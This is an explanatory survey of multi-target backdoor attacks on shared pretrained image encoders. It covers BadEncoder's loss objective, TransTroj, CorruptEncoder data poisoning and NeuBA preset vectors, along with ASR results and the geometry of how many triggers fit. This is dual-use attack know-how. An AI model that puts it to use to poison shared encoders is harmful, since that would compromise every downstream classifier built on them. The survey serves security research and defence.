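# Backdoors with several targets in one pretrained image encoder

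## How one image encoder comes to serve many classifiers, and what a backdoor in it does

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers that other models use in place of the image. Training a good encoder takes more images and computing power than most organisations have, so they download one that somebody else trained and build their own classifiers on it. Someone who tampers with the encoder before they download it can affect every classifier built on it.

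A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in an image, and then it predicts the attacker's chosen class, the target class. A multi-target backdoor consists of several triggers in one encoder, each with its own target class. The encoder's capacity is the number of triggers it can hold while all of them still work and ordinary accuracy stays acceptable. Interference occurs when the presence of one trigger and its target changes how another behaves.

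Three unrelated organisations might download the same image encoder. A maker of driver-assistance software uses it to recognise traffic signs, a mapping company uses it to read house numbers from street photographs, and a picture archive uses it to sort photographs of everyday objects such as aeroplanes, trucks and horses. The public datasets GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign), SVHN (digits from house numbers in Google Street View) and STL10 (ten kinds of everyday object) can stand in for these tasks. All three datasets appear in *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), which set out the threat of a backdoor in such an encoder.

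### Where the encoder comes from

Older image models learned from pictures that people had labelled by hand. Self-supervised training does without the labels and sets the network an artificial task that the images alone can supply. SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind, takes a batch of N images and makes two altered versions of each, for instance by cropping at random and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N versions into feature vectors, and a small extra network, which the user later discards, maps each of these to another vector z. Training then lowers the following quantity for every two versions i and j of the same image:

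$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The fraction is large when two versions of one image resemble each other more than they resemble anything else in the batch. Training uses no labels, but pictures of trucks still tend to end up near each other in feature space, which makes the vectors useful to people who did not train the encoder.

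Encoders and their training sets have grown a great deal since SimCLR. Meta AI's announcement *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the largest version of the encoder has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion images. Since few users could run that version, Meta also released smaller encoders trained to imitate it.

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million images with their captions. A batch of N pairs has N correct matches and N × (N−1) wrong ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct matches and lowers that of the wrong ones, so images and sentences come to share one feature space. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) say in *DINOv3*, the technical report on Meta's model, that SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, later encoders of the same family as CLIP, were trained on more than 40 billion pairs.

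### What users build on it

Using an encoder takes the least computation when it is frozen, meaning its weights are left unchanged. The sign company runs its labelled photographs through the encoder and trains a small classifier, called the head, on the resulting feature vectors. The head can be as small as a single linear layer, which in *LeVLJEPA* (2026) takes 768 numbers and returns one score per class. Jia and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers.

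Training simple classifiers on a frozen encoder is no longer an inferior option. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers on a frozen Perception Encoder, with only a few labelled images per class, beat the best earlier results on a standard set of 11 datasets by 4.6 to 11.0 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the better encoder. Freezing also saves computation, because several heads can use the same feature vector. Meta AI advertises this advantage and mentions NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which uses the earlier DINOv2 in Mars exploration robots that must run several vision tasks on little computing power. One organisation may therefore have many heads on a single running copy of the encoder, whereas the three organisations in the example each run their own copy.

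With a CLIP-type encoder, the user can skip the head. For zero-shot classification, the picture archive writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a truck"), has the text encoder turn the captions into vectors, and assigns each image to the caption with the highest cosine similarity. This needs no labelled images, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task. With an untampered CLIP, Jia and colleagues measured 94.60% zero-shot accuracy on everyday objects, close to the 97.09% they got with a trained head. On traffic signs, zero-shot accuracy was 29.83%, compared with 82.36% with a trained head. On house numbers it was 11.73%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits, compared with 70.60%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP's original paper, has the same gap between objects and signs: two of its models reached 98.2% and 99.3% on STL10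 (objects) but only 43.3% and 50.3% on GTSRB (signs). The archive might well go without a head, but the other two organisations would be unwise to do so.

Some users fine-tune instead, adding a head and training the whole network, including the encoder, on their own data. They do this when frozen features leave out something they need. For example, *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs the missing parts of fossil leaves. With DINOv3 frozen, the system completed the leaves only to a generic rounded outline. When training could also change the encoder, it recovered the margins of the particular specimen. LoRA is a compromise between freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices alongside them, and is one of three common strategies that *DinoDental* (2026) compares on dental images.

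A frozen encoder runs the supplier's weights unchanged, whether it is used with a classifier head or a set of captions. Fine-tuning gradually changes those weights and may damage a backdoor in them. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes frozen use as the typical way to deploy CLIP in retrieval systems and larger vision-language models.

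### Who the attacker is, and what changes in the encoder

Jia and colleagues consider two attackers. One is an untrustworthy supplier who trains the encoder and releases it with a backdoor. The other is a third party who takes someone else's clean encoder, alters its weights to add a backdoor, and republishes it, for example on GitHub. Both attackers have the encoder, a set of unlabelled images, and one or more pictures of each target class, called reference images, which anyone can collect from the internet. Neither attacker sees the users' data or can interfere with how users train their classifier heads.

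Later work has kept this setting with small changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, assume a malicious publisher on a model hub such as Hugging Face and a user who fine-tunes the whole model. The attacker in *BadCLIP++* (2026) is a provider of CLIP models who controls all of pretraining. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, add that people who download an encoder usually have no access to the data or procedure that produced it, so they cannot check how it was trained.

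An attacker without access to the encoder can also slip doctored images into the data an honest supplier trains on, as in *CorruptEncoder* (2022). Surveys such as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues' *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) class this data poisoning separately from direct changes to the weights. The distinction matters for capacity because an attacker who edits the weights has far more control over what is put into the encoder.

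Each route changes the encoder in much the same way. Ordinary images keep roughly the feature vectors they had before, but any image with the trigger gets a vector close to those of the reference images. Suppose the trigger is a white square in the corner and the reference image shows a priority sign. The sign company trains its head on clean photographs, and the head correctly learns which region of feature space belongs to priority signs. When the encoder receives a photograph of a stop sign with a white square in the corner, it maps the photograph to that region, and the head classifies it as a priority sign. The head is working correctly, and inspecting its training data would reveal nothing wrong. In zero-shot use, the triggered image lands near the caption of the target class, so it is also classified as the target.

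### How researchers measure it

Three percentages describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a classifier built on the untampered encoder labels correctly. Backdoored accuracy is the same measurement for a classifier built on the tampered encoder. Some researchers, including Abbasi and colleagues, use "clean accuracy" for both and report the change. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test images with the trigger that the backdoored classifier assigns to the target class.

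For example, Jia and colleagues tested a backdoor on 12,600 images of traffic signs. The trigger was a white square of 10 × 10 pixels on images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the target class was the priority sign.

| Measurement on traffic signs | Clean encoder | Tampered encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| Triggered images classified as "priority sign" | 2.79% (about 350) | 98.64% (about 12,430) |

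A user who compared only the accuracies would have no reason to worry. The 2.79% is the baseline, the share of these images that a clean classifier also labels as priority signs, correctly or by mistake. Here it is small enough to ignore. For house numbers it was 37.53%, because the target was the digit one, the most common digit in an unbalanced collection. An ASR of 40% would be alarming for the signs but would mean little for the house numbers, where it is close to the baseline. With zero-shot CLIP and the digit zero as target, the baseline was 53.55%.

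Papers also differ in which images they count toward ASR. Jia and colleagues put the trigger on every test image, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, a perfect clean classifier would then score 10%. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) leaves those images out, so the same classifier would score zero. It also trains each downstream model from several random starting points and reports the best ASR for each class, which makes the attack look stronger than an average would. These differences matter little when an attack works almost every time, but they matter more for weak triggers, which one would expect in an encoder with many targets.

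### Four things that go by the name "multi-target"

In its loosest sense, the word covers an attack with only one trigger. If an attacker ties a trigger to sunflowers, every downstream task with a sunflower class is exposed. Wang and colleagues tested this on three object-recognition datasets, CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256, and measured ASRs of 100%, 98.68% and 98.79% after fine-tuning. *CorruptEncoder*, which poisons the training data instead, reports 89.9% to 92.7% for a dog breed that occurs in three tasks. These attacks have several victims, but the encoder has to store only one association, so the results are little evidence of how many it can hold. The method would also be of little use against the three organisations above, because their tasks have no class in common.

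An attacker who cares only about house numbers might want a choice of wrong answers, such as "one" triggered by a white square and "seven" by a green square. The encoder then has to keep the two associations separate. Both go through the same head, and the attacker does not target the sign company or the archive. Jia and colleagues tested this kind of attack with three classes of everyday objects.

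To compromise all three organisations, the attacker needs a trigger for each task. In another of Jia and colleagues' experiments, a white square at the bottom right was the trigger for the priority sign, a green square at the upper left for the digit one, and a purple square in the middle for the truck. Wang and colleagues did the same with five tasks. This is the arrangement that matters most to organisations that share a backbone, because one altered file gives the attacker a chosen error in each of their systems. But the attacker must guess, before releasing the encoder, which classes the users will care about.

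Zhang and colleagues avoid the guessing, but their attacker can't choose in advance which class each trigger will produce. They tie each of six small chessboard patches to a preset feature vector instead of one taken from a reference image. The class a patch produces depends on the user's classifier head, and even on the random initialization of that head, so the attacker has to find it by trying the patch. Their image tasks had only two classes each, which gave six patches a good chance of covering both. With more classes, full coverage is doubtful. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of CIFAR-10, a set of ten object classes, and found that none of the preset vectors fell among those of the dog images.

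In the most ambitious kind of multi-target backdoor, the attacker chooses the target after training. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, train a second network T that takes an image x and any class c and produces a version of the image with a trigger made for that class. The backdoored classifier f then satisfies f(T(c, x)) = c for every c. Older attacks allowed only one wrong answer per image, because the trigger either sent every image to the same class or sent each class to a fixed other one, such as the next on the list. *SFIBA* (2025) can also target every class, and its attacker only has to manipulate the training data. But both works attack a complete classifier, whose classes the attacker knows. An encoder has no list of classes when the supplier releases it. Users the attacker may not know choose the 43 signs, the ten digits or the ten objects later, so a classifier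 with a backdoor for every class is weak evidence that an encoder could carry as many.

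## What the attack objective and the geometry of feature space predict

An attacker who releases a tampered encoder has no classifier head to train against, so the attack has to work entirely on feature vectors. Jia and colleagues wrote the attack as a single quantity to minimise, for any number of triggers. Their formula therefore gives some idea of what should change as the number of triggers grows, even without experiments.

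### The objective for several pairs

A trigger–target pair is one trigger together with the downstream task and class it should produce. Suppose there are t pairs. Write f for the clean encoder and f′ for the tampered one, which starts as a copy of f. Pair i has a trigger eᵢ and rᵢ reference images, xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on, and x ⊕ eᵢ means image x with that trigger added. D is the attacker's collection of unlabelled images, |D| is its size, and s is cosine similarity. Jia and colleagues define three terms:

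$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|\,\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e_i),\,f'(x_{ij})\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i}\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=1}^{r_i} s\big(f'(x_{ij}),\,f(x_{ij})\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

The tampered encoder minimises L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the attacker sets.

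L₀ covers every combination of a pair, one of its reference images and an unlabelled image. It adds the pair's trigger to the unlabelled image and measures how similar the result is to the reference image in feature space. Because of the minus sign, higher similarity means lower loss. L₁ compares only the reference images' features before and after the tampering, and L₂ does the same for the ordinary images in D. With both weights at 1, the default in these experiments, a perfect attack would have a total loss of −3.

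The tampered encoder f′ produces both of the features that L₀ compares, so L₀ alone would be satisfied if the features of triggered and reference images matched anywhere in feature space. L₁ determines where they match by keeping the reference images' features where the clean encoder put them.

L₀ and L₁ are averages over reference images, so a pair with rᵢ reference images has weight rᵢ/Σr, and each added pair reduces the weight of the others. If the traffic-sign pair has three reference images and the digit and truck pairs have one each, the traffic-sign pair accounts for three fifths of L₀. If all t pairs have the same number of images, each has weight 1/t, which is 2% for 50 pairs. The weight of the term that protects clean images stays at λ₂ regardless of the number of pairs.

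An average can also hide a failure. If four of five pairs reach a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their reference images and the fifth reaches 0.79, the average and L₀ are the same as if all five had reached 0.95. One of the five organisations might therefore be safe from the attack even though the loss is low. A low final loss, or an ASR averaged over targets, is poor evidence that an encoder holds t working pairs, so ASR needs to be measured for each pair.

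The objective has no term that compares triggers, so it does not directly penalize cross-activation, in which one trigger produces another trigger's target. It separates the triggers indirectly, because L₁ keeps the reference images of different classes at their old, distinct positions and L₀ maps each trigger to its own reference images. The objective also has no term for images that carry two triggers, so it does not predict how the encoder would respond to them.

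### Removing one term at a time

Jia and colleagues tested each term of the attack objective by leaving it out. They used a single pair, with "truck" in the everyday-objects task as the target. A classifier built on a clean encoder had 76.14% accuracy on that task and labelled 10.38% of triggered images as trucks.

| Term left out | Backdoored accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.18% | 99.73% |
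| L₀ (triggered images towards reference images) | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| L₁ (reference images stay put) | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| L₂ (clean images stay put) | 50.08% | 9.09% |

The result without L₀ is unsurprising, since nothing then links the trigger to trucks. Without L₁, the attack works a little more than half the time. The last row is stranger, because removing L₂ also destroys the attack, even though L₂ is meant to preserve ordinary accuracy. *BadEncoder* attributes this to the classifier built on the damaged features, which no longer recognises the reference image as a truck. Triggered images may still land next to the reference image, but the classifier gives that region another label.

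Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They ran the attack with three truck photographs, one at a time. The ASR was 99.73% with one photograph, but 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, which the head misclassified. With all three together, it was 99.24%.

A pair can therefore fail even when the encoder meets the objective exactly, and each additional pair adds another chance of such a failure. As a rough illustration, suppose each pair has one reference image, and each image independently has a 76% chance of being classified correctly, about the accuracy on this task. The chance that all ten images for ten pairs are classified correctly is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. By default, the experiments assume a reference image that the head classifies correctly, so the high headline figures mostly exclude this kind of failure.

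The ASR stayed high with λ₁ as large as 10, but it began to fall once λ₂ rose above about 1. So even with one pair, putting more weight on keeping clean features in place makes the trigger less effective. There is no matching ablation with several pairs, so whether this trade-off gets steeper as t grows can only be inferred.

### Is there enough room?

Feature space has room for many target directions. ResNet-18, the network in most of these experiments, returns 512 numbers per image, so 512 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, and far more can fit if they overlap slightly. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, or 0.044 for d = 512. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) rely on the same scaling in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* when they treat a trigger as nearly perpendicular to the difference between two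 classes.

The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard result that n dimensions can hold $e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^2 n)}$ directions whose pairwise cosines are all at most ε in absolute value, where Ω leaves out a constant factor in the exponent. A simple calculation with random directions shows that this constant is at least 1/4. With a constant of 1/4, 512 dimensions can hold about 100,000 directions with cosines up to 0.3.

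A closely related problem arises in superposition, where a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a unit that reads one stored feature picks up interference of order √(k/d) from the others, where k is the number of features active at once. An attacker normally puts one trigger on an image, so k is 1 and the interference is again about 0.04. Two triggers on one image would raise it to about 0.06.

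These figures overstate the room an attacker has, because target classes are not random directions. A standard ResNet computes its features by averaging values that cannot be negative, so the cosine between two images' feature vectors cannot be negative either. If the 512 numbers were the absolute values of random draws from a bell curve, the cosine for two unrelated images would be about 0.64. Still, three pairs, or even fifty, are few compared with the number of directions available. An attacker would probably meet some other limit before running out of room for targets, though no experiment in *BadEncoder* tests this.

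### Where trouble is likelier to start

The head can confuse closely related target classes long before the feature space is full. Suppose it assigns each image to whichever of two reference images is nearer in angle, and the cosine between those references is c. A triggered image is certain to get the right label only if its cosine with its own reference exceeds √((1+c)/2). For two perpendicular classes, that threshold is 0.71, so the weak pair at 0.79 in the earlier example would be classified correctly. For two similar speed-limit signs with a cosine of 0.95, the threshold is 0.987, so even a triggered image with a cosine of 0.95 to its own reference might be classified as the wrong sign.

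Some evidence suggests that related classes lie close together. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) describes overlap between related features as useful because it lets a network generalise from one to the other, although this concerns language models. Wang and colleagues suggest that small distances between classes may explain their weakest single-target result, 91.47% on the 256 classes of Caltech 256, but they did not measure those distances.

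The encoder also has to recognise each trigger in any image, which is harder than finding a direction in feature space to map it to. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review a similar gap between storing features and computing them. For certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth that can compute every task needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Trigger recognition is not one of those tasks, but the result is a reason not to infer the encoder's capacity for backdoors from the number of free directions.

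The encoder must also recognise a trigger when it varies slightly, since *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes that a backdoor meant for realistic use must survive compression and resizing. Each trigger therefore covers a range of similar patterns, and these ranges are more likely to overlap as triggers are added. For classifiers with a trigger for every class, *FFCBA* (2025) requires the features of different triggers to differ enough for a one-to-one match with the classes, and *SFIBA* argues that triggers confined to separate regions of the image interfere less. The three coloured squares in *BadEncoder* are an easy case because they differ in both colour and position.

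Confusion between triggers may nonetheless be the smaller problem. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025), the average attack success rate fell to 65.94% with 50 targets, but the measured confusion between triggers never exceeded 0.35%, so most of the drop must have had another cause.

Conflict during training is a plausible one. All the pairs change the same weights. Let gᵢ be the gradient of pair i's loss, the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, and let wᵢ be the pair's weight in the total. A small training step of size η changes pair i's loss by approximately

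$$-\eta \sum_{k} w_k\, g_i \cdot g_k$$

where the sum includes the terms that protect reference images and clean images. Whenever gᵢ · gₖ is negative, progress on k sets pair i back. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so gradients in random directions would hardly affect each other. Gradients from real pairs are less independent, because the triggers pass through the same filters and the clean images constrain them all.

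*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) found that success fell as the number of targets rose in a very different attack, in which the hardware that runs the model activates the backdoor and the targets are particular images. The tests used two to five target images, with 100 runs per setting. Success could stay above 50% for up to four images, but beyond that the attack was ineffective. The paper's explanation is that moving several unrelated images close to a decision boundary while keeping the model useful creates conflicting objectives. Nobody separated this conflict from other causes, and backdoors with patch triggers in an image encoder evidently do better, since they worked for three pairs in Jia and colleagues' tests.

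#### What recent theory covers

The most precise recent theory of backdoors covers one trigger and two classes. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyse a single artificial neuron that responds to the square of one feature. They compare a frozen random feature with one that adapts to the poisoned data. In 512 dimensions, the frozen feature's overlap with the trigger would typically be only about 4% of the maximum, so it barely responds to the trigger. The adaptive feature's overlap settled at 60% to 95% of the maximum.

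Whether the features are frozen or learned affects how conspicuous a trigger has to be. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many training images, the trigger must be ten times stronger with frozen features but only about three times stronger with learned ones. An attacker who retrains an encoder benefits from the smaller increase, since the features can adapt. But one learned feature cannot align with many nearly perpendicular triggers at once. The theory covers only a single trigger. By extension, t triggers would need roughly t separate detectors, all formed without disturbing the clean features.

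Flynn and colleagues add that a trigger of given strength works best along a direction in which ordinary images vary little. They prove this for a linear classifier with squared loss and see the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on two classes of CIFAR-10. If it holds for encoders, an attacker with many triggers would use up the directions with the least variation and have to place later triggers along directions with more. Success would then decline gradually as triggers are added, with no sharp limit on their number. This prediction is an extrapolation, because their model has only one trigger.

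*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs that a family of classifiers can label in any combination without changing its answers on ordinary data. If the capacity is at least k for groups of triggered inputs, an attacker can carry out k attacks with k triggers at once, a result that *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates. For example, if ordinary data occupy 100 of 512 dimensions, a linear classifier's weights in the other 412 have no effect on ordinary inputs, so an attacker can use them freely.

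This fits the idea that capacity comes from whatever the clean task leaves unused. It also suggests that a general-purpose encoder may be harder to attack, because it has to stay useful for tasks the attacker has never seen and may have less unused capacity. However, the theorem is about two-class classifiers with poisoned training data, and it proves only that a suitable classifier exists. It does not show that gradient descent would find an encoder with k working pairs.

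### Aiming at preset vectors

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker has chosen a target class and found an image of it. NeuBA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, requires neither because it uses preset feature vectors, which the attacker can place as far apart as the encoder allows. The calculation of how much room the feature space has therefore fits NeuBA better than it fits the attack that uses reference images.

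*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to place the vectors, for language models with words as triggers. For a task with two labels, one trigger gets a vector V and another gets −V. A linear head trained by the user picks the label from the sign of a score, which is w·V + b for the first trigger and −w·V + b for the second. The triggers therefore get different labels whenever |w·V| > |b|. If |b| is larger, both get the label that b favours. A standard ResNet could not output both V and −V, because its features are never negative.

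For more labels, Shen and colleagues compared two layouts. One is a sequence of nine vectors that changes gradually from all −1 to all +1. The other divides the vector into three blocks and uses every combination of signs, which gives eight vectors at the corners of a cube. They repeated the training ten times and counted the share of labels that at least one trigger produced. The chance columns below show the average share if every trigger landed on a label uniformly at random.

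| Task | Gradual layout | Chance | Cube layout | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, 4 labels | 75% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects, 4 labels | 77.5% | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube, 9 labels | 45.6% | 65% | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube, with 17 and 16 triggers | 58% | 86% | 82% | 85% |

The cube is clearly better than the sequence, but only about as good as random assignment. If each trigger landed on one of ten digits at random, an attacker would need 29 triggers on average to reach all ten, and 187 to reach all 43 traffic signs. With reference images, 10 and 43 triggers would be enough. Heads rarely divide feature space evenly, so preset vectors would probably require more than 29 and 187.

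In the worst case, every trigger produces the same label, so extra triggers give the attacker no extra targets. This happened when Zhang and colleagues attacked a version of the image network VGGNet with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside the network. In both the waste-sorting task and the traffic-sign task, all six triggers led to the same label. They saw similar behaviour in other networks with batch normalisation, including ResNet. The rescaling parameters were much larger than in a clean model, and they guessed that the backdoor was stored there.

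Reference images avoid this dependence on chance. In the plot where the preset vectors missed the CIFAR-10 dogs, Wang and colleagues found that dog photographs from the internet fell in the same region as those dogs. But each pair works only on tasks that contain its class, whereas a preset vector affects every head. A single patch tied to a preset vector could give the sign company a wrong sign, the mapping company a wrong digit and the archive a wrong object, if the association survives any fine-tuning. But six patches might give six different wrong answers in one system and only one in another.

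## Experiments that put several targets into one encoder

The geometry of feature space suggests that an encoder should easily hold three or five targets. Jia and colleagues tried three, Wang and colleagues tried five, and nearly every trigger worked almost every time. It is harder to tell how much the targets interfered with one another, because the single-target comparison runs often differ in other ways too.

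### Three coloured squares

Jia and colleagues planted their triggers in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In one test, all three targets belonged to the everyday-objects task. A white square at the bottom right triggered "airplane", a green one at the upper left triggered "truck", and a purple one in the middle triggered "horse". The ASRs were 99.73% for airplane, 100% for truck and 99.86% for horse. Accuracy on ordinary images was 75.61%, against 76.14% with the clean encoder, a difference of about 42 images out of 8,000. Encoders with a single pair scored between 75.66% and 76.18% on this task, so adding the second and third pairs lowered accuracy very little.

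Because the three targets shared one head, this test also limits how often the triggers could have been confused with one another. At most 0.27% of the images with the white square, about 22 images, could have been classified as trucks or horses. But the test was easy, because the squares are very distinct and airplanes, trucks and horses look very different.

The other test used one target per task, the arrangement that threatens the sign company, the mapping company and the picture archive together. The single-target runs give a comparison for each task:

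| Task and target | ASR alone | ASR with two other pairs | Trigger alone | Trigger with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, "priority sign" | 98.64% | 93.35% | White, bottom right | White, bottom right |
| House numbers, "one" | 99.14% | 100% | White, bottom right | Green, upper left |
| Everyday objects, "truck" | 99.73% | 100% | White, bottom right | Purple, middle |

Accuracy again showed little sign of the backdoors. It was 82.98% on signs, compared with 81.84% for the clean encoder, and 75.75% on objects, compared with 76.14%. On house numbers it rose from 58.50% to 69.74%, but it rose by about as much in the single-target runs, so the number of targets is not the reason. Jia and colleagues suspect that the additional training happens to improve the features for these cluttered pictures.

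Only the attack on traffic signs worked less well when the target shared an encoder with others. It failed on about 840 of 12,600 triggered signs, up from about 170. Random variation in the test images would change the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the two encoders did behave differently. The sign comparison is also the fairest of the three because the trigger and the reference image stayed the same.

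For house numbers and trucks, the trigger changed along with the number of pairs, so the small gains might come from the new squares and could hide a small loss caused by the other pairs. The look of a patch can matter. In *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, which introduced CorruptEncoder, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that a patch of randomly coloured pixels worked better than a plain white or purple one, which they attributed to such patches being more unusual in the training images.

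A plausible reason that ASR dropped for signs and not for the others is that the sign trigger was only just large enough. On this encoder, Jia and colleagues needed a 10 × 10 pixel square to get a high ASR on signs, whereas 5 × 5 was enough for objects and 3 × 3 for house numbers. All the squares in the three-task test were 10 × 10, so the sign trigger was at its minimum size and the other two were well above theirs. If each extra pair weakens every trigger slightly, ASR would drop on signs first.

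That is a guess, and other changes to the attack lower the ASR on signs just as much. With a single pair and 10,000 unlabelled images, the attacker reached an ASR on signs of 98.19% when the images came from CIFAR-10 and 93.27% when they were photographs of food. An attacker with only one target might therefore also see a drop of five points.

### Five tasks from one file

The triggers in TransTroj, the attack by Wang and colleagues, are instead faint changes to the whole image that alter no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker designs each trigger so that even the clean encoder places triggered images closer to the target class, and then alters the encoder so that they match it. The encoder was again a ResNet-18, but trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. Each ASR is for a downstream model whose user had fine-tuned the whole network.

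Wang and colleagues built one tampered encoder with five triggers and used it for five tasks. The tasks were CIFAR-100 and the two Caltech collections, which all contain many kinds of object, traffic signs, and Oxford-IIIT Pet, which has 37 breeds of cat and dog. For three of the five targets they also published a single-target run with the same class and dataset:

| Task and target | ASR alone | ASR with four other pairs | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, one pair | Accuracy, five pairs |
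|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, leopard | 100% | 99.89% | 80.11% | 80.17% | 79.75% |
| Caltech 101, sunflower | 98.68% | 98.21% | 96.14% | 95.79% | 95.45% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet, Samoyed | 99.73% | 99.51% | 88.09% | 88.42% | 87.79% |
| Traffic signs, yield sign | no matching run | 99.98% | 98.54% | no matching run | 98.80% |
| Caltech 256, dog | no matching run | 99.27% | 82.03% | no matching run | 81.04% |

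The ASR fell in all three matched cases, by 0.11, 0.47 and 0.22 points, or about 11, 8 and 8 test images. The leopard result is weak evidence of interference because an ASR of 100% cannot rise. The sunflower result is not much stronger, because the same trigger's ASR also fell during fine-tuning when it was alone in its encoder, from 99.71% after the first pass through the data to 98.68% after the twentieth. Even if there is interference, an effect this small would hardly matter to an attacker.

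Accuracy shows a slightly more regular pattern. The five-pair encoder scored 0.34 to 0.63 points lower than the single-pair encoder in each matched case. On Caltech 256, where the targets don't match, it scored 81.04%, compared with 81.27% to 81.32% for three single-pair encoders. On CIFAR-100, however, single-pair encoders ranged from 79.71% to 80.25% depending on the target, and the five-pair result falls inside that range. The four additional pairs may have lowered accuracy by a few tenths of a point, a drop that a user without a clean encoder for comparison would not notice.

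With five pairs in the encoder, the yield-sign trigger worked on 99.98% of images, while the priority-sign trigger in Jia and colleagues' encoder dropped to 93.35% with only three. So neither traffic signs nor a ResNet-18 always causes such a drop. The experiments differ in the kind of trigger, the size of the images, how the encoder was trained and how users adapt it, and any of these might explain the better result.

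TransTroj depends heavily on the design of its trigger. When Wang and colleagues attacked with sunflower as the only target and replaced the designed trigger with an ordinary patch, the ASR on Caltech 101 fell from 98.68% to 10.94%. A designed trigger already moves images towards the target in the clean encoder, so part of the association comes from the trigger rather than the altered weights. The published results do not give the share of triggered images that a clean model assigns to the target, so it is unclear how much the encoder had to store for each of the five pairs.

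### More victims than triggers

A trigger can work on every task that contains its target class. Besides sunflower, Wang and colleagues tested leopard and kangaroo, each as the only target in its encoder. All three classes occur in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. On these tasks, the leopard trigger had ASRs of 100%, 97.24% and 99.04%, and the kangaroo trigger 99.99%, 98.21% and 97.39%. On Caltech 101, the ASR varied by up to 1.4 points between the three classes, about three times as much as the four additional pairs changed it for sunflower.

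These runs suggest that the five-pair encoder was more dangerous than its five published ASRs indicate. Its leopard and sunflower triggers should each work on three of the five tasks, so at least nine combinations of trigger and task should work. An organisation could therefore be exposed to a trigger that the attacker planted to target someone else.

Wang and colleagues tested each trigger only on the task it was meant for. A full test would run all five triggers on all five downstream models. On Caltech 256, a Samoyed ought to count as a dog, so the Samoyed trigger and another trigger would give the same wrong answer. The attacker would then have fewer distinct errors to choose from than there are pairs.

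### Targets planted through the training data

The attacker in CorruptEncoder poisons the training images and never edits the encoder's weights. Each poisoned image contains both the trigger and an object of the target class. Contrastive training treats two crops of one image as a match, so when one crop shows the object and the other shows the trigger, the encoder learns similar features for both.

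Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested three target classes in one task, then three tasks with one target each. In both cases they used a different trigger for each target and compared separate attacks with a simultaneous one. They concluded that the simultaneous attacks succeed, but they published the attack success rates only in a bar chart, so small losses are hard to judge.

Some targets are harder to plant than others, even when each is planted alone. Across seven classes attacked one at a time, the ASR ranged from 83.4% for a lorikeet to 99.4% for a komondor, a breed of dog. The range was wider when the encoder was trained on captioned images, as CLIP is, from 57% for rottweilers to 97.7% for street signs. An attacker who planted several of these targets at once would get strong and weak pairs even if the pairs did not interfere with each other. A weak pair in a multi-target encoder is therefore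 evidence of interference only if the same pair is stronger when planted alone.

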